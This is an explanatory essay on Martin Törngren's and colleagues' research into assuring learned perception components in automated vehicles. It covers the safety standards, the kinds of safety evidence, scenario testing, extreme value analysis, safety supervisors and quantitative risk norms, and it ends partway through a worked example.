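# Martin Törngren on assuring machine-learning components in safety-critical cyber-physical systems

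## Why do learned components trouble safety engineers, and what do the standards cover?

Martin Törngren has been professor of embedded control systems at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm since 2002, according to his KTH profile, *Martin Törngren*. He works on the architecture and safety of computer-controlled machines. He also directs TECoSA, a Swedish national centre for trustworthy edge computing, which takes place near the machines that depend on it rather than in a distant data centre.

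A *cyber-physical system*, such as a pacemaker or a national power grid, joins computation and communication with physical processes. The *automated driving system* is the kind that matters most here. It is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, make up its *operational design domain*. Some parts of an automated driving system follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others are *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical learned component is a neural network that estimates the positions of pedestrians and other vehicles from camera images.

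A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, take their definition from a British defence standard. Because this definition ties safety to an environment, the operational design domain limits what the safety case has to cover, as Gyllenhammar, Johansson, Warg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*. If a car drives only on dry motorways, its safety case need not show that it can handle icy village streets, but must show that it will stay off them.

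### Physical, software and data-driven parts

In an article for the 2021 *Vision* of the European computing network HiPEAC, Törngren divides the parts of a cyber-physical system into physical, software and data-driven parts. Physical parts supply structure, energy and force. They are hard to change once built, and their complexity comes from interacting physical phenomena, mostly with slow effects on the whole system.

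Software is flexible because programming languages hide the machine underneath, so a programmer can express almost any behaviour. Törngren credits these abstractions with the success of software, but they also hide time and energy, which engineers cannot ignore in a brake controller. A program can also be in an enormous number of states, and one error can very quickly have effects everywhere through a network.

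Learned, or data-driven, components replace some of the programming with training. They can make predictions, which lets a system act ahead of events. But they depend heavily on large amounts of good data, and poor training becomes another possible cause of system failure.

A vehicle contains all three kinds of parts and can suffer the faults of each. Törngren's list of possible causes for a single failure includes software bugs, broken hardware, uncertainty in the environment, improper training and security attacks. Part of the trouble is tracing a failure to its cause. For example, dirt on a lens might blur the image, so that the network misplaces a cyclist and the planning software computes a path that would be safe if that position were right. Each part might still pass its own tests. Engineers usually handle complexity by dividing a system and working on the pieces separately, but Törngren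 writes that with cyber-physical systems, "however we divide it, there will be interfaces and dependencies everywhere".

The environment adds to the difficulty. Törngren describes a "cone of uncertainty", the range of unforeseen things that may happen, which widens when an automated vehicle goes into service. A robot behind a factory fence works in surroundings that its engineers arranged, while a car on an open road encounters children, roadworks and drivers who react to the car itself. More demanding surroundings also require more sensors and more elaborate algorithms, which make the vehicle itself harder to analyse. Törngren concludes that it becomes hard to say when a vehicle is ready for approval, and that supervision and learning have to continue after deployment because some of the unknowns will emerge only in use.

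### Does it matter whether the network understands?

Törngren (2026) repeats the comparison and adds humans to it in his May slides for *Cyber-Physical Systems and Digitalization*. He describes data-driven systems as having "narrow superhuman performance", but also as opaque, with billions of parameters, and as "brittle, no real understanding".

The last phrase is the weak one, because it is out of date as a statement about what AI in general can do. In 2026 AI systems have proved long-open mathematical conjectures and finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though one can still argue about the word "understanding". Törngren seems to recognise some of this progress. Another slide in the same set, titled "The (narrowing) AI gap", describes modern generative AI as a hybrid system, though it also describes language models as statistical machines without common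 sense. The phrase may fit better for a camera network in a car, which is much more specialised than the models behind those results.

Whether a component understands anything matters little for safety, though. Engineers can vouch for a steel spring, which understands nothing, because they know its load limit and how it wears. They need to know something about when and how often a part will fail, and they may not know this even for a very capable component.

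A made-up example shows why good average performance is not enough. Suppose a network misses a visible pedestrian in one frame out of 10,000, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. Wrongly treating the misses as independent would put the chance of ten in a row, a third of a second, at 1 in 10^40. In practice, whatever caused the first miss, such as low sun or an unusual coat, is usually still there in the next frame. The average is therefore a very poor guide to the chance of missing one particular person for three seconds.

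Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) described much the same difficulty in *Safely Entering the Deep*. They accepted reports that deep neural networks (networks with many layers) had beaten humans at specific classification tasks, but worried that such networks would occasionally fail on new inputs and that nobody could determine in advance when. The safety argument therefore depends only on two of the three words on Törngren's slide, "opaque" and "brittle".

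### A missed pedestrian under ISO 26262

Suppose a car is driving on a city street at dusk and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The camera works and the processor carries out every instruction correctly, but the network's output contains no pedestrian. The car does not brake, even though no part of it has broken.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, is the main standard for *functional safety* in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers begin with the hazards malfunctions could cause. They rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how severe the harm would be. Together, the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard and refine the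 goals step by step into requirements on hardware and software. They check every step against the one before it and test the finished parts against their requirements. Higher integrity levels require more rigorous methods.

None of this covers the missed pedestrian, because it addresses only hazards caused by malfunctions, and nothing has malfunctioned. The driver's ability to control the situation is also a poor criterion for a vehicle that may have no driver.

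If a manufacturer treats the miss as a software fault anyway, the methods in ISO 26262 are hard to apply. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews every software requirement in the edition then in force and finds two obstacles. The first is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can state completely what a component must do. Nobody can write complete rules for what counts as a pedestrian, which is why developers use training examples in the first place, but a finite set of examples cannot cover every case as a specification would. The second obstacle is that people cannot read a neural network the way they read code, so an inspector has little to inspect.

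Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262 still applies to learned components. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then calculated what share of the total weight belongs to methods that still apply, averaged over the four integrity levels.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
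|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here means checking one design step against the previous one, for instance by inspection. A pedestrian detector has both problems, so its shares can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is about a quarter for verification and half for testing. These figures are rough because they depend on a judgement about each method, but the loss is large however one interprets them.

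Swedish industry had come to a similar view by then. Borg and colleagues report on six workshops in a project whose partners included Volvo's truck and car companies. They conclude that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The participants left several questions open, including what complete test coverage could mean. Coverage normally measures how much of the code the tests have run, but processing a single image can run nearly all of a neural network's code, because the network's behaviour is encoded in its trained weights.

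Another question was whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, so that the standard's target rates for those failures would apply. However, misclassifications recur whenever similar conditions do, whereas random hardware failures occur regardless of what is in front of the car. The workshops' running example, an animal detector, showed a further difficulty. Missing an animal risks a collision, but a manufacturer cannot simply make the detector more sensitive, because a false alarm risks hard braking and a crash from behind.

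Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, most of them in the automotive and aerospace industries. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared for machine learning in safety-critical products. All this describes the situation at the time, and later standards respond to it.

ISO 26262 is still needed because cameras and processors break. Gyllenhammar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the standard provides many elements of a relevant safety case.

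### What ISO 21448 adds

ISO 21448 covers *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is insufficient even though nothing has broken. The missed pedestrian is a clear example of such an insufficiency. A preliminary version of the standard came out in 2019 and the full version in 2022. Törngren's May 2026 slides list the 2022 edition.

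As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain, the standard sorts the driving scenarios within the operational design domain into four areas, by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know of them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The pedestrian at dusk starts in Area 3, because nobody knows that the network fails there. If a test drive or a simulation reveals the failure, the scenario moves to Area 2, and the engineers can improve the sensor, add a second one of another type, retrain the network or exclude dusk from the operational design domain. They then test again.

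This gives the failure a name and a process for handling it, which ISO 26262 did not. It cannot list what is in Area 3, and Törngren's cone of uncertainty applies again here. Finding one more hazardous scenario shows that the search works, but not how many are left. Salay and Czarnecki raised a second limitation while the standard was still a draft. The draft dealt with the weaknesses of algorithms in hazard analysis and whole-vehicle testing, but had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements of ISO 26262, so an engineer with a failing pedestrian detector would learn that it needed improving but not much about how to build a better one.

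### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, starts from the safety argument instead of the process. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case built from explicit claims and included long lists of topics for the case to consider. The current third edition, from March 2023, extended the scope to autonomous trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports. It assumes that no human supervises the driving.

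For the car at dusk, the maker would have to claim something like "the vehicle detects pedestrians early enough to avoid them throughout its operational design domain" and support the claim with evidence. Setting out the claim and its evidence together helps expose gaps. If all the test data come from bright days, a reviewer can see that the evidence doesn't support the whole claim.

UL 4600 also uses *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the vehicles are in use. One indicator could be a count of how often the camera network misses a pedestrian whom another sensor on the same car has detected. A rising count would show that the claim is failing, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Gyllenhammar and colleagues cite UL 4600 only on this point. They note that their own approach needs similar monitoring because it relies on fleet data to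 confirm or reject its models.

### The two newest documents

ISO has since published two documents that directly address learned components and automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. One of its annexes analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, a problem the Swedish workshops had described.

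The main additions concern how AI errors arise and what to do at each stage. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the missed pedestrian is an output insufficiency, and a causal model helps trace it to a possible cause, such as a training set with few people in dark clothes at dusk. The guidance treats a dataset much as older standards treat software, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. It also covers operation, when the maker collects field data and, if necessary, retrains the system and approves it again.

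This help has limits. According to the introduction, detailed requirements are not possible because uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too fast. The document instead offers principles from which each project builds its own argument, and it leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. According to ISO's summary, it also does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, the method used in the pedestrian detector.

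ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole driving system and replaces a technical report from 2020. It applies to automation levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the vehicle drives itself but a person must take over on request, and at level 4 no one needs to take over within the vehicle's operational design domain. The document describes a layered safety case, field monitoring and the choice of risk acceptance criteria. An annex applies the AI guidance of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

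A quantitative acceptance criterion limits how often the vehicle may cause a given kind of harm, so how much a detection error matters depends on its consequences. If the network detects a pedestrian late, the car is more likely to have time to stop at 20 km/h than at 60 km/h.

Both documents are still in their first edition. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

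In his slides, Törngren lists the two with ISO 21448 as the new safety standards for road vehicles, next to the question "Safe enough, how to get there, continuous assurance?" In the joint 2025 paper, Gyllenhammar and colleagues follow ISO/TS 5083 in using quantitative acceptance criteria, but they find that its guidelines stay high-level to avoid being too restrictive. Its table of contents supports this finding, since the main text ends on page 38 and more than a hundred pages of informative annexes hold most of the worked examples.

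They think ISO/PAS 8800 could help assure the learned components that a vehicle uses to perceive its surroundings, but they write that safety cases for complex systems with such components remain an open challenge even with this document. That seems right, since the document leaves each project to make its own safety argument. A manufacturer that follows it will know what kinds of evidence to collect about its pedestrian detector, but will still have to decide how much is enough.

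## Which kinds of safety evidence still work for learned components?

A manufacturer needs to know which kinds of safety evidence are useful for a neural network before deciding how much evidence is enough. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren examined this question in a 2025 review, *The Road to Safe Automated Driving Systems*, by assessing 17 methods of providing safety evidence against eight challenges of automated driving. Törngren also supervised Gyllenhammar's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

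*Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, a companion document by the same three authors, restates the challenges. Two concern uncertainty about the surroundings and about how other road users interact with the vehicle. Three come from complexity: the system makes every driving decision itself, consists of many interwoven functions, and has to adapt when some of them degrade. The remaining three are very high dependability requirements, the validation of learned components, and frequent software releases.

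In *Collection of research gaps*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren list the combinations of method and challenge where they see a problem, and rate each problem as a fundamental challenge, an obstacle or unclear. The last column below gives their entries for learned components. Where a method has no entry, they recorded no such problem.

| Group | Methods | Problems with learned components |
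|---|---|---|
| Design techniques | Operational design domain, hazard analysis, process arguments, contract-based design, supervisor architectures | Process arguments: unclear. Contract-based design: obstacle |
| Verification and validation | Field operational tests, extreme value theory, scenario-based testing, formal methods | Scenario-based testing: "C" (undefined). Formal methods: obstacle |
| Runtime risk assessment | Operational data collection, threat assessment, out-of-distribution detection, dynamic risk assessment | Dynamic risk assessment: unclear |
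| Runtime adaptation | Degradation strategies, runtime certification, dynamic safety management, precautionary safety | Dynamic safety management: obstacle |

The "C" may be a misprint for "FC", the authors' code for a fundamental challenge. Apart from that entry, they list 19 fundamental challenges, none about learned components. Twelve come from the two kinds of uncertainty and four from the system's responsibility for its own driving decisions. By this count, the open road is a deeper problem for these methods than the neural network. But the two are hard to separate, because developers use neural networks largely to cope with surroundings that nobody can describe in rules.

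### Evidence from the design

Hazard analysis has no entry for learned components, but it accounts for four of the 19 fundamental challenges. Engineers list hazards mainly by hand, and they cannot show that a list for an open road is complete. For a pedestrian detector, it is easy to write down "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian" but much harder to list the conditions that cause the failure, such as a grey coat against a low sun. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that data from deployed vehicles could eventually show whether the list is complete, but the first deployment needs a safety case before any such data exist.

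A process argument infers safety from how people built the system, for example from their reviews and adherence to a standard. The authors consider its value for learned components unclear. They also note that, more generally, nobody knows numerically how much such activities contribute to safety. Careful labelling of training images surely helps, but an engineer can't work out from it whether the network will miss one pedestrian in 10,000 or one in a million.

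Contract-based design is more precise: each part comes with a guarantee that holds as long as certain assumptions do. For a brake, the contract might guarantee a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road. Engineers can replace one part without re-examining the whole vehicle, provided the new part meets the same contract. For a camera network, the contract might guarantee that the network reports every pedestrian within 40 metres in daylight.

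Small changes to a network's input can cause large changes in its output. Two images may look identical to a person and satisfy the same contract's assumptions, yet the network may detect the pedestrian in only one of them. To make the contract's guarantee true, engineers would have to narrow the assumptions to exclude the image on which the network fails, but they usually can't describe what makes it fail. The paper concludes that contracts for such components require highly dependable monitoring while the vehicle drives, including out-of-distribution detection.

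Formal methods have a related limit. An engineer models a system mathematically and proves that it meets a requirement in every case the model allows, whereas tests only sample the cases. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies this to how engineers divide a safety requirement for the whole vehicle among its components. The proof can replace some of the reviews and tests of that division.

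Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. It covers 7 metres during half a second of processing and then needs about 12 metres to stop at 8 m/s². An engineer could prove that the car stops in time if the network reports the pedestrian from at least 25 metres away and the brakes perform as specified. The proof turns a vague requirement on the network into a definite one, but it assumes that the network meets the requirement, which is the part most in doubt. Proving that too would require a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody has, for the reasons given in the previous section. Gyllenhammar and colleagues accordingly rate formal methods as facing an obstacle with learned components, though they find these methods suitable for limited components in well-defined settings.

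### Searching for critical scenarios

If engineers cannot prove that the network works, they can test it in situations where it might fail. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), to which Törngren and Gyllenhammar contributed, examines how researchers look for such situations. It analyses 86 papers published between January 2017 and August 2020, selected from 929 candidates.

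They distinguish three levels of scenario. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps off the kerb at dusk". A *logical scenario* turns this into parameters with ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 60 km/h and a pedestrian 5 to 40 metres away. A *concrete scenario* gives every parameter a single value, so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

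Nearly 55% of the methods produce test cases by searching a logical scenario for dangerous concrete scenarios. Trying every combination of parameter values is rarely possible. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, which would take over 300 years to test at one simulation per second. The search therefore uses sampling, or an optimiser that moves towards more dangerous values. It needs a measurable stand-in for danger, such as the *time to collision*, which is how long the car would take to hit something if neither changed course or speed. Because the stand-in is imperfect, the scenarios the search selects do not fully match those that are critical in reality.

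A more basic problem is that turning a scenario described in words into parameters can leave out factors that matter. Zhang and colleagues note that an unknown critical scenario can come from an unknown combination of known factors or from a factor nobody has thought of. Searching a logical scenario can only find the combinations. If the colour of the coat is not among the parameters, the optimiser will never vary it. Of the 86 studies, 81 varied moving objects such as other vehicles, but only 30 varied environmental conditions such as weather, an obvious source of trouble for a camera.

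None of the 86 studies gave an explicit operational design domain either, which makes it hard to say how much of the domain a set of tests covers. These figures describe the field up to 2020. A later review, *Categorizing Data-Driven Methods for Test Scenario Generation to Assess Automated Driving Systems*, covers 64 studies up to January 2023 on data-driven methods alone.

The 2025 review describes the coverage problem with three overlapping sets. A contains all scenarios that can occur within the operational design domain, G contains the scenarios that the engineers have generated, and C contains those that are critical for the system. Ideally, G would include every scenario that is in both A and C. In practice it misses some, which leaves dangerous scenarios untested. It also includes superfluous scenarios that are harmless or that the vehicle would never encounter.

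The last kind arises because an automated driving system chooses how to drive. A test might begin with the car 10 metres behind a lorry at 90 km/h. If the system always keeps a longer distance, even a bad result is irrelevant. A change in driving style can therefore alter which tests matter, even if the roads and the weather stay the same.

Learned components have a problem that Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe as "non-interpolatable results". If a car can stop in time from 40 km/h and from 60 km/h under the same conditions, an engineer can safely assume that it can also do so from 50 km/h. A network that detects a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 30 metres will probably also detect one at 25 metres, but the two tests do not establish that it will. More closely spaced tests make the gaps smaller without removing them. This seems to be the most serious objection specific to learned components,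 because nearly all testing relies on inferring what happens between the tested cases.

One response is to estimate how often the system fails across the whole range, without trying to know every individual case. Random simulation can do this, but most of its runs contain only uneventful driving. *Subset simulation* reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It keeps the most dangerous runs, generates variations of them and repeats. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2026), a study without Törngren, reports injury probabilities comparable to those from random simulation with less than a thousandth of the samples. These estimates apply to the simulated world. For a camera network, they are of little use unless the simulator reproduces the glare, dirt and clothing that cause missed detections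 in practice.

### How many hours of driving would be enough?

Driving on real roads avoids this problem. It also does not require anyone to specify what the network should do or understand how it works, because the engineers only count crashes. But collecting enough evidence this way takes a lot of driving.

Suppose the target is at most 10^-8 fatalities per hour, or one in 100 million hours, and that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, a fleet exactly at the target must have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

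e^(−10^-8 × T) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) × 10^8 ≈ 3 × 10^8 hours.

Driving 3 × 10^8 hours would take 1,000 cars about 34 years, day and night, and would cover 15 billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10^8 hours. Even a system whose true fatality rate was half the target would usually fail the test, because the fleet would have a 78% chance of at least one fatality in the first 3 × 10^8 hours.

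All this assumes that the cars and the conditions stay the same throughout the test. A major software update could invalidate much of the test record. The review lists high dependability requirements and frequent releases as fundamental challenges for field tests, and Zhang and colleagues call validation by mileage infeasible. Mileage testing can still reveal problems and rule out a system much worse than the target.

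### Inferring crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so engineers can collect a useful number of them in far less driving. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme values. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that traffic researchers fit a curve to the most dangerous events they observe and extend it to the point of collision.

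In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, including Törngren, measured danger with the *Brake Threat Number*, which describes how hard it is to avoid a collision by braking. A value of 0 means no threat, and above 1 braking can no longer prevent the collision (*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, 2024). In its simplest form, the number is the deceleration the car needs divided by the most it can achieve. For example, a car that travels at 50 km/h and can brake at up to 8 m/s² has a Brake Threat Number of about 0.6 when an obstacle is 20 metres ahead and about 1 at 12 metres.

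Wu and colleagues then had to decide how dangerous an event must be to count as extreme. If the threshold is too low, ordinary driving distorts the curve, and if it is too high, too few events remain to fit the curve. They chose the threshold by optimising several criteria together. They estimated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals, using field data from Volvo Cars vehicles, so the method can produce a quantitative estimate from a realistic amount of driving.

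The intervals matter because the extrapolation is very sensitive. The standard formula for the chance that an event above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a fleet records 200 events above a Brake Threat Number of 0.5 in 10,000 hours, and that σ is 0.05. Reaching 1 means exceeding the threshold by 0.5, which gives these collision rates:

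| Shape ξ | Estimated collisions per hour | One collision in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^-5 | 50,000 hours |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 9 × 10^-7 | 1.1 million hours |
| −0.05 | 2 × 10^-8 | 52 million hours |

With 200 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data could be compatible with all three rows, which differ by a factor of 1,000. More data would narrow the range. Estimating fatalities from collisions would take a further step.

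*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) found that the choice of danger measure also strongly affects the conclusions. The estimates can be checked against what happens on the road, and *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) did this with a field test of 250,000 kilometres. A test of that size can check predictions about moderately rare events, but it covers only a sixty-thousandth of the 15 billion kilometres in the calculation above, so it cannot directly confirm an estimate for events as rare as the target.

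Gyllenhammar and colleagues stress that the results are only as representative as the data. In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, for example, Morando found a higher risk with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front, than with human drivers. Morando attributes this to the human baseline, which represented unusually cautious driving. For an automated vehicle, the data should also come from the system actually driving, because other people react to what it does. Collecting such data puts them at risk before anyone has shown that the system is safe.

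The missed pedestrian at dusk illustrates another weakness of extrapolating from near misses to crashes. Most near misses might involve traffic that the car detected correctly, such as a vehicle that cut in and forced it to brake hard. They provide little evidence about crashes in which the car never brakes because its network detected nothing. If the car calculates the Brake Threat Number from the same network's output, it will not even record the event as a near miss, since an undetected pedestrian poses no threat in its data. According to the review, a threat measure is difficult to validate if it depends on learned components, and a measure without this dependence could help to validate those components. An independent sensor could provide such a measure. Extreme value theory still looks like the most promising way to reduce the hours of driving, but it needs separate evidence about what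 the network fails to detect.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Despite these difficulties, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues finished a safety case for a learned component, which they report in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The component is part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in an industrial simulator. SMIRK combines a radar, a single camera, a neural network that detects pedestrians and an anomaly detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, *SMIRK*). The preliminary version of ISO 21448 guided its development.

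The team used AMLAS, a framework for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, to build a complete safety case for the learned component within what *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes as a "minimalistic" operational design domain. The team published both the system and the safety case under an open-source licence, so outsiders can check the argument for flaws, which manufacturers rarely allow.

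SMIRK shows that a neural network does not by itself make a safety case impossible. This fits the 2025 review, in which the fundamental challenges come mostly from uncertainty and from responsibility for driving decisions. SMIRK operates in a very narrow domain in a simulator, which removes most of the uncertainty, and it only assists a driver rather than choosing a route, a lane or a following distance. That leaves mainly the problem of the learned component, and the team found a way to argue for its safety.

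It is less clear how far the approach extends. A complete safety case supports each of its claims with evidence, but the claims may be much weaker than a limit of 10^-8 fatalities per hour. The evidence also comes from simulated images, and evidence for a real camera would have to be collected separately. The greatest uncertainty is how much work a larger domain would require. Rain, darkness, crowds and parked cars each require new data and tests, and they also occur together. Five such conditions with four levels each make 1,024 combinations. Testing each condition separately is not enough, because a neural network's results for one combination do not carry over reliably to another.

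## How can a vehicle act safely when its perception may be wrong?

Testing before release cannot cover every combination of conditions, so part of the protection has to operate while the vehicle drives. One approach is to have a simpler system check the complicated one. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how this might work in an automated vehicle.

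### A second channel that can take over

A second copy of the driving system would help if a computer broke, but it would leave most of the safety problem unsolved. Engineers would still have to show that the design is safe, and the same bug or fog could make both copies fail at once. Two different designs would be less likely to fail together, but it is unclear what the car should do when they disagree.

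Törngren and colleagues instead propose a nominal channel, which does all the normal driving, and a separate *supervisor*, which checks the nominal channel and can start a safe fallback. The supervisor has its own sensors, and its algorithms rely on explicit models, such as the physics of braking, because engineers can verify those more easily than a neural network. It only has to drive long enough to reach a *minimal risk condition*, such as a standstill at the side of the road. It still has to choose a safe place to stop, because a car that stops in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash.

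Some of the supervisor's checks concern the state of the nominal channel and the vehicle. It looks for error reports, for instance, and compares the path that the nominal channel planned with the path the car actually takes. Because the nominal channel is too complex for such checks to find every error, the supervisor also checks the traffic situation. A situation counts as safe if

R̂(m_t, Δt) < R_max,

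where m_t is the observed situation, R̂ is the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds and R_max is the highest acceptable risk.

If another driver suddenly swerves into the lane, the nominal channel should perform the safety manoeuvre, since it has the more detailed model of the surroundings. The supervisor takes over if the nominal channel fails to do so or develops an error during the manoeuvre. It also takes over if the risk becomes too high in ordinary traffic, because this suggests an error that the other checks missed. The nominal channel can also monitor the supervisor by checking for a regular signal from it. If the signal stops, the car goes to a minimal risk condition.

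This works best against broken hardware and faulty software. Törngren and colleagues left open which channel should detect the problem when a network misses a pedestrian even though nothing has broken. A simpler, more cautious detector in the supervisor might catch some of the misses, but it might also brake for things that are not there. They thought it reasonable to assume that a supervisor could not overcome all the limits of the nominal channel's perception.

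### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating risk

A warning would help when the network's output is doubtful. *Out-of-distribution detection* means recognising at runtime that an input is unlike a learned component's training data. One method compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review such techniques for safety assurance and treat handling novel situations as a task that continues throughout a system's life.

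Gyllenhammar and colleagues explain in the companion to their 2025 review that engineers can rely on a network's validation results as long as the detector restricts the network to the kinds of input they validated it on.

Choosing the threshold is difficult, though. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar images. At 30 images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every three seconds, and the car cannot stop each time. Engineers could require an alarm to last a full second before the car reacts, but at 50 km/h the car covers 14 metres in that second. The detector may also miss the cases that matter most. To the network, a pedestrian in a grey coat against a low sun might look like the empty roads in its training data. The network would then miss the pedestrian, and the detector would raise no alarm.

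*Dynamic risk assessment* estimates, while the car drives, how likely the current situation is to lead to harm. The R̂ in the supervisor's check is one example. The estimate might draw on the positions of other road users, their probable movements and the state of the brakes. Including more factors improves the estimate, but building the models then takes more data. Many of the inputs still come from learned components, especially predictions of what other people intend to do.

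Both methods therefore need safety evidence of their own. Gyllenhammar and colleagues list how to ensure the integrity of such runtime methods as a research gap. They consider high dependability requirements an obstacle for out-of-distribution detection, but rate their effect on dynamic risk assessment as unclear. A monitor that catches 90% of a network's misses on average may not reduce them tenfold in practice, because it could catch far fewer in fog, when most of the misses happen. Small changes to a network can also greatly alter how well a detector works, so engineers have to evaluate the detector again after retraining the network. However, a risk estimator can be simpler than the driving system it checks, which should make it easier to assure.

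### A budget for accidents

A supervisor mostly reacts to danger that is already there. The car could also drive more cautiously beforehand, but engineers would then have to decide how much caution is enough.

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, proposed a way to set this limit. Gyllenhammar was one of the authors, but Törngren was not. A *quantitative risk norm* is a list of loss events, such as injuries of a given severity, each with a highest acceptable frequency. Warg and colleagues group the outcomes into consequence classes ν_j, such as light injuries or deaths, and the accidents into incident types I_k, such as hitting a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h. The vehicle meets the norm if, for every class ν_j,

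Σ_k f(ν_j, I_k) < f_acceptable(ν_j),

where f(ν_j, I_k) is how often incidents of type I_k lead to consequences of class ν_j. If the norm allowed 10^-7 severe injuries per hour, for instance, collisions with pedestrians could account for 4 × 10^-8, collisions with vehicles for 3 × 10^-8 and everything else for 2 × 10^-8.

The "everything else" category makes the list complete by definition, whereas a list of hazards on an open road can never be complete. Engineers still have to estimate how often accidents in that category will happen. Warg and colleagues also do not set the limits, since what society accepts is partly a political question.

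The norm restricts outcomes and lets designers choose how to meet it. Suppose a fault halves a car's braking from 8 to 4 m/s². Under ISO 26262 this could be a serious hazard, because a human driver expects full braking. An automated driving system that has detected the fault can compensate by driving more slowly. The car in the previous section's example needed 19 metres in total to stop from 50 km/h with full braking, and with the fault it can stop in the same distance from about 38 km/h.

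### Precautionary safety, step by step

*Precautionary safety* applies this idea to every risk in the norm. It limits driving decisions in advance so that the predicted frequency of each loss event stays within the norm. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, a poster with Törngren among its authors, use the following notation. S_i is the current situation, E is an adverse event such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, B is the behaviour that follows, such as how hard the car brakes, and L_k is a loss event. For a single adverse event, the condition in these terms is

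P(E | S_i) × P(L_k | S_i, E, B) ≤ QRN(L_k | S_i).

The first factor is the *exposure*, or how often the event occurs. The second is the chance that it leads to the loss, given the car's speed, brakes and perception. The right-hand side is the frequency the norm allows. If several adverse events can cause the same loss, their products must be added.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. An animal enters the road in front of the car 10^-4 times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours.
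2. At the current speed, the chance that this leads to a severe injury is 10^-2. This takes into account how far away the car would detect the animal, how hard it could brake and how often its perception fails.
3. The predicted frequency of severe injuries is 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6 per hour. The norm allows 10^-7, so the car is driving too fast.
4. The car must slow down until the chance of a severe injury is 10^-7 / 10^-4 = 10^-3.

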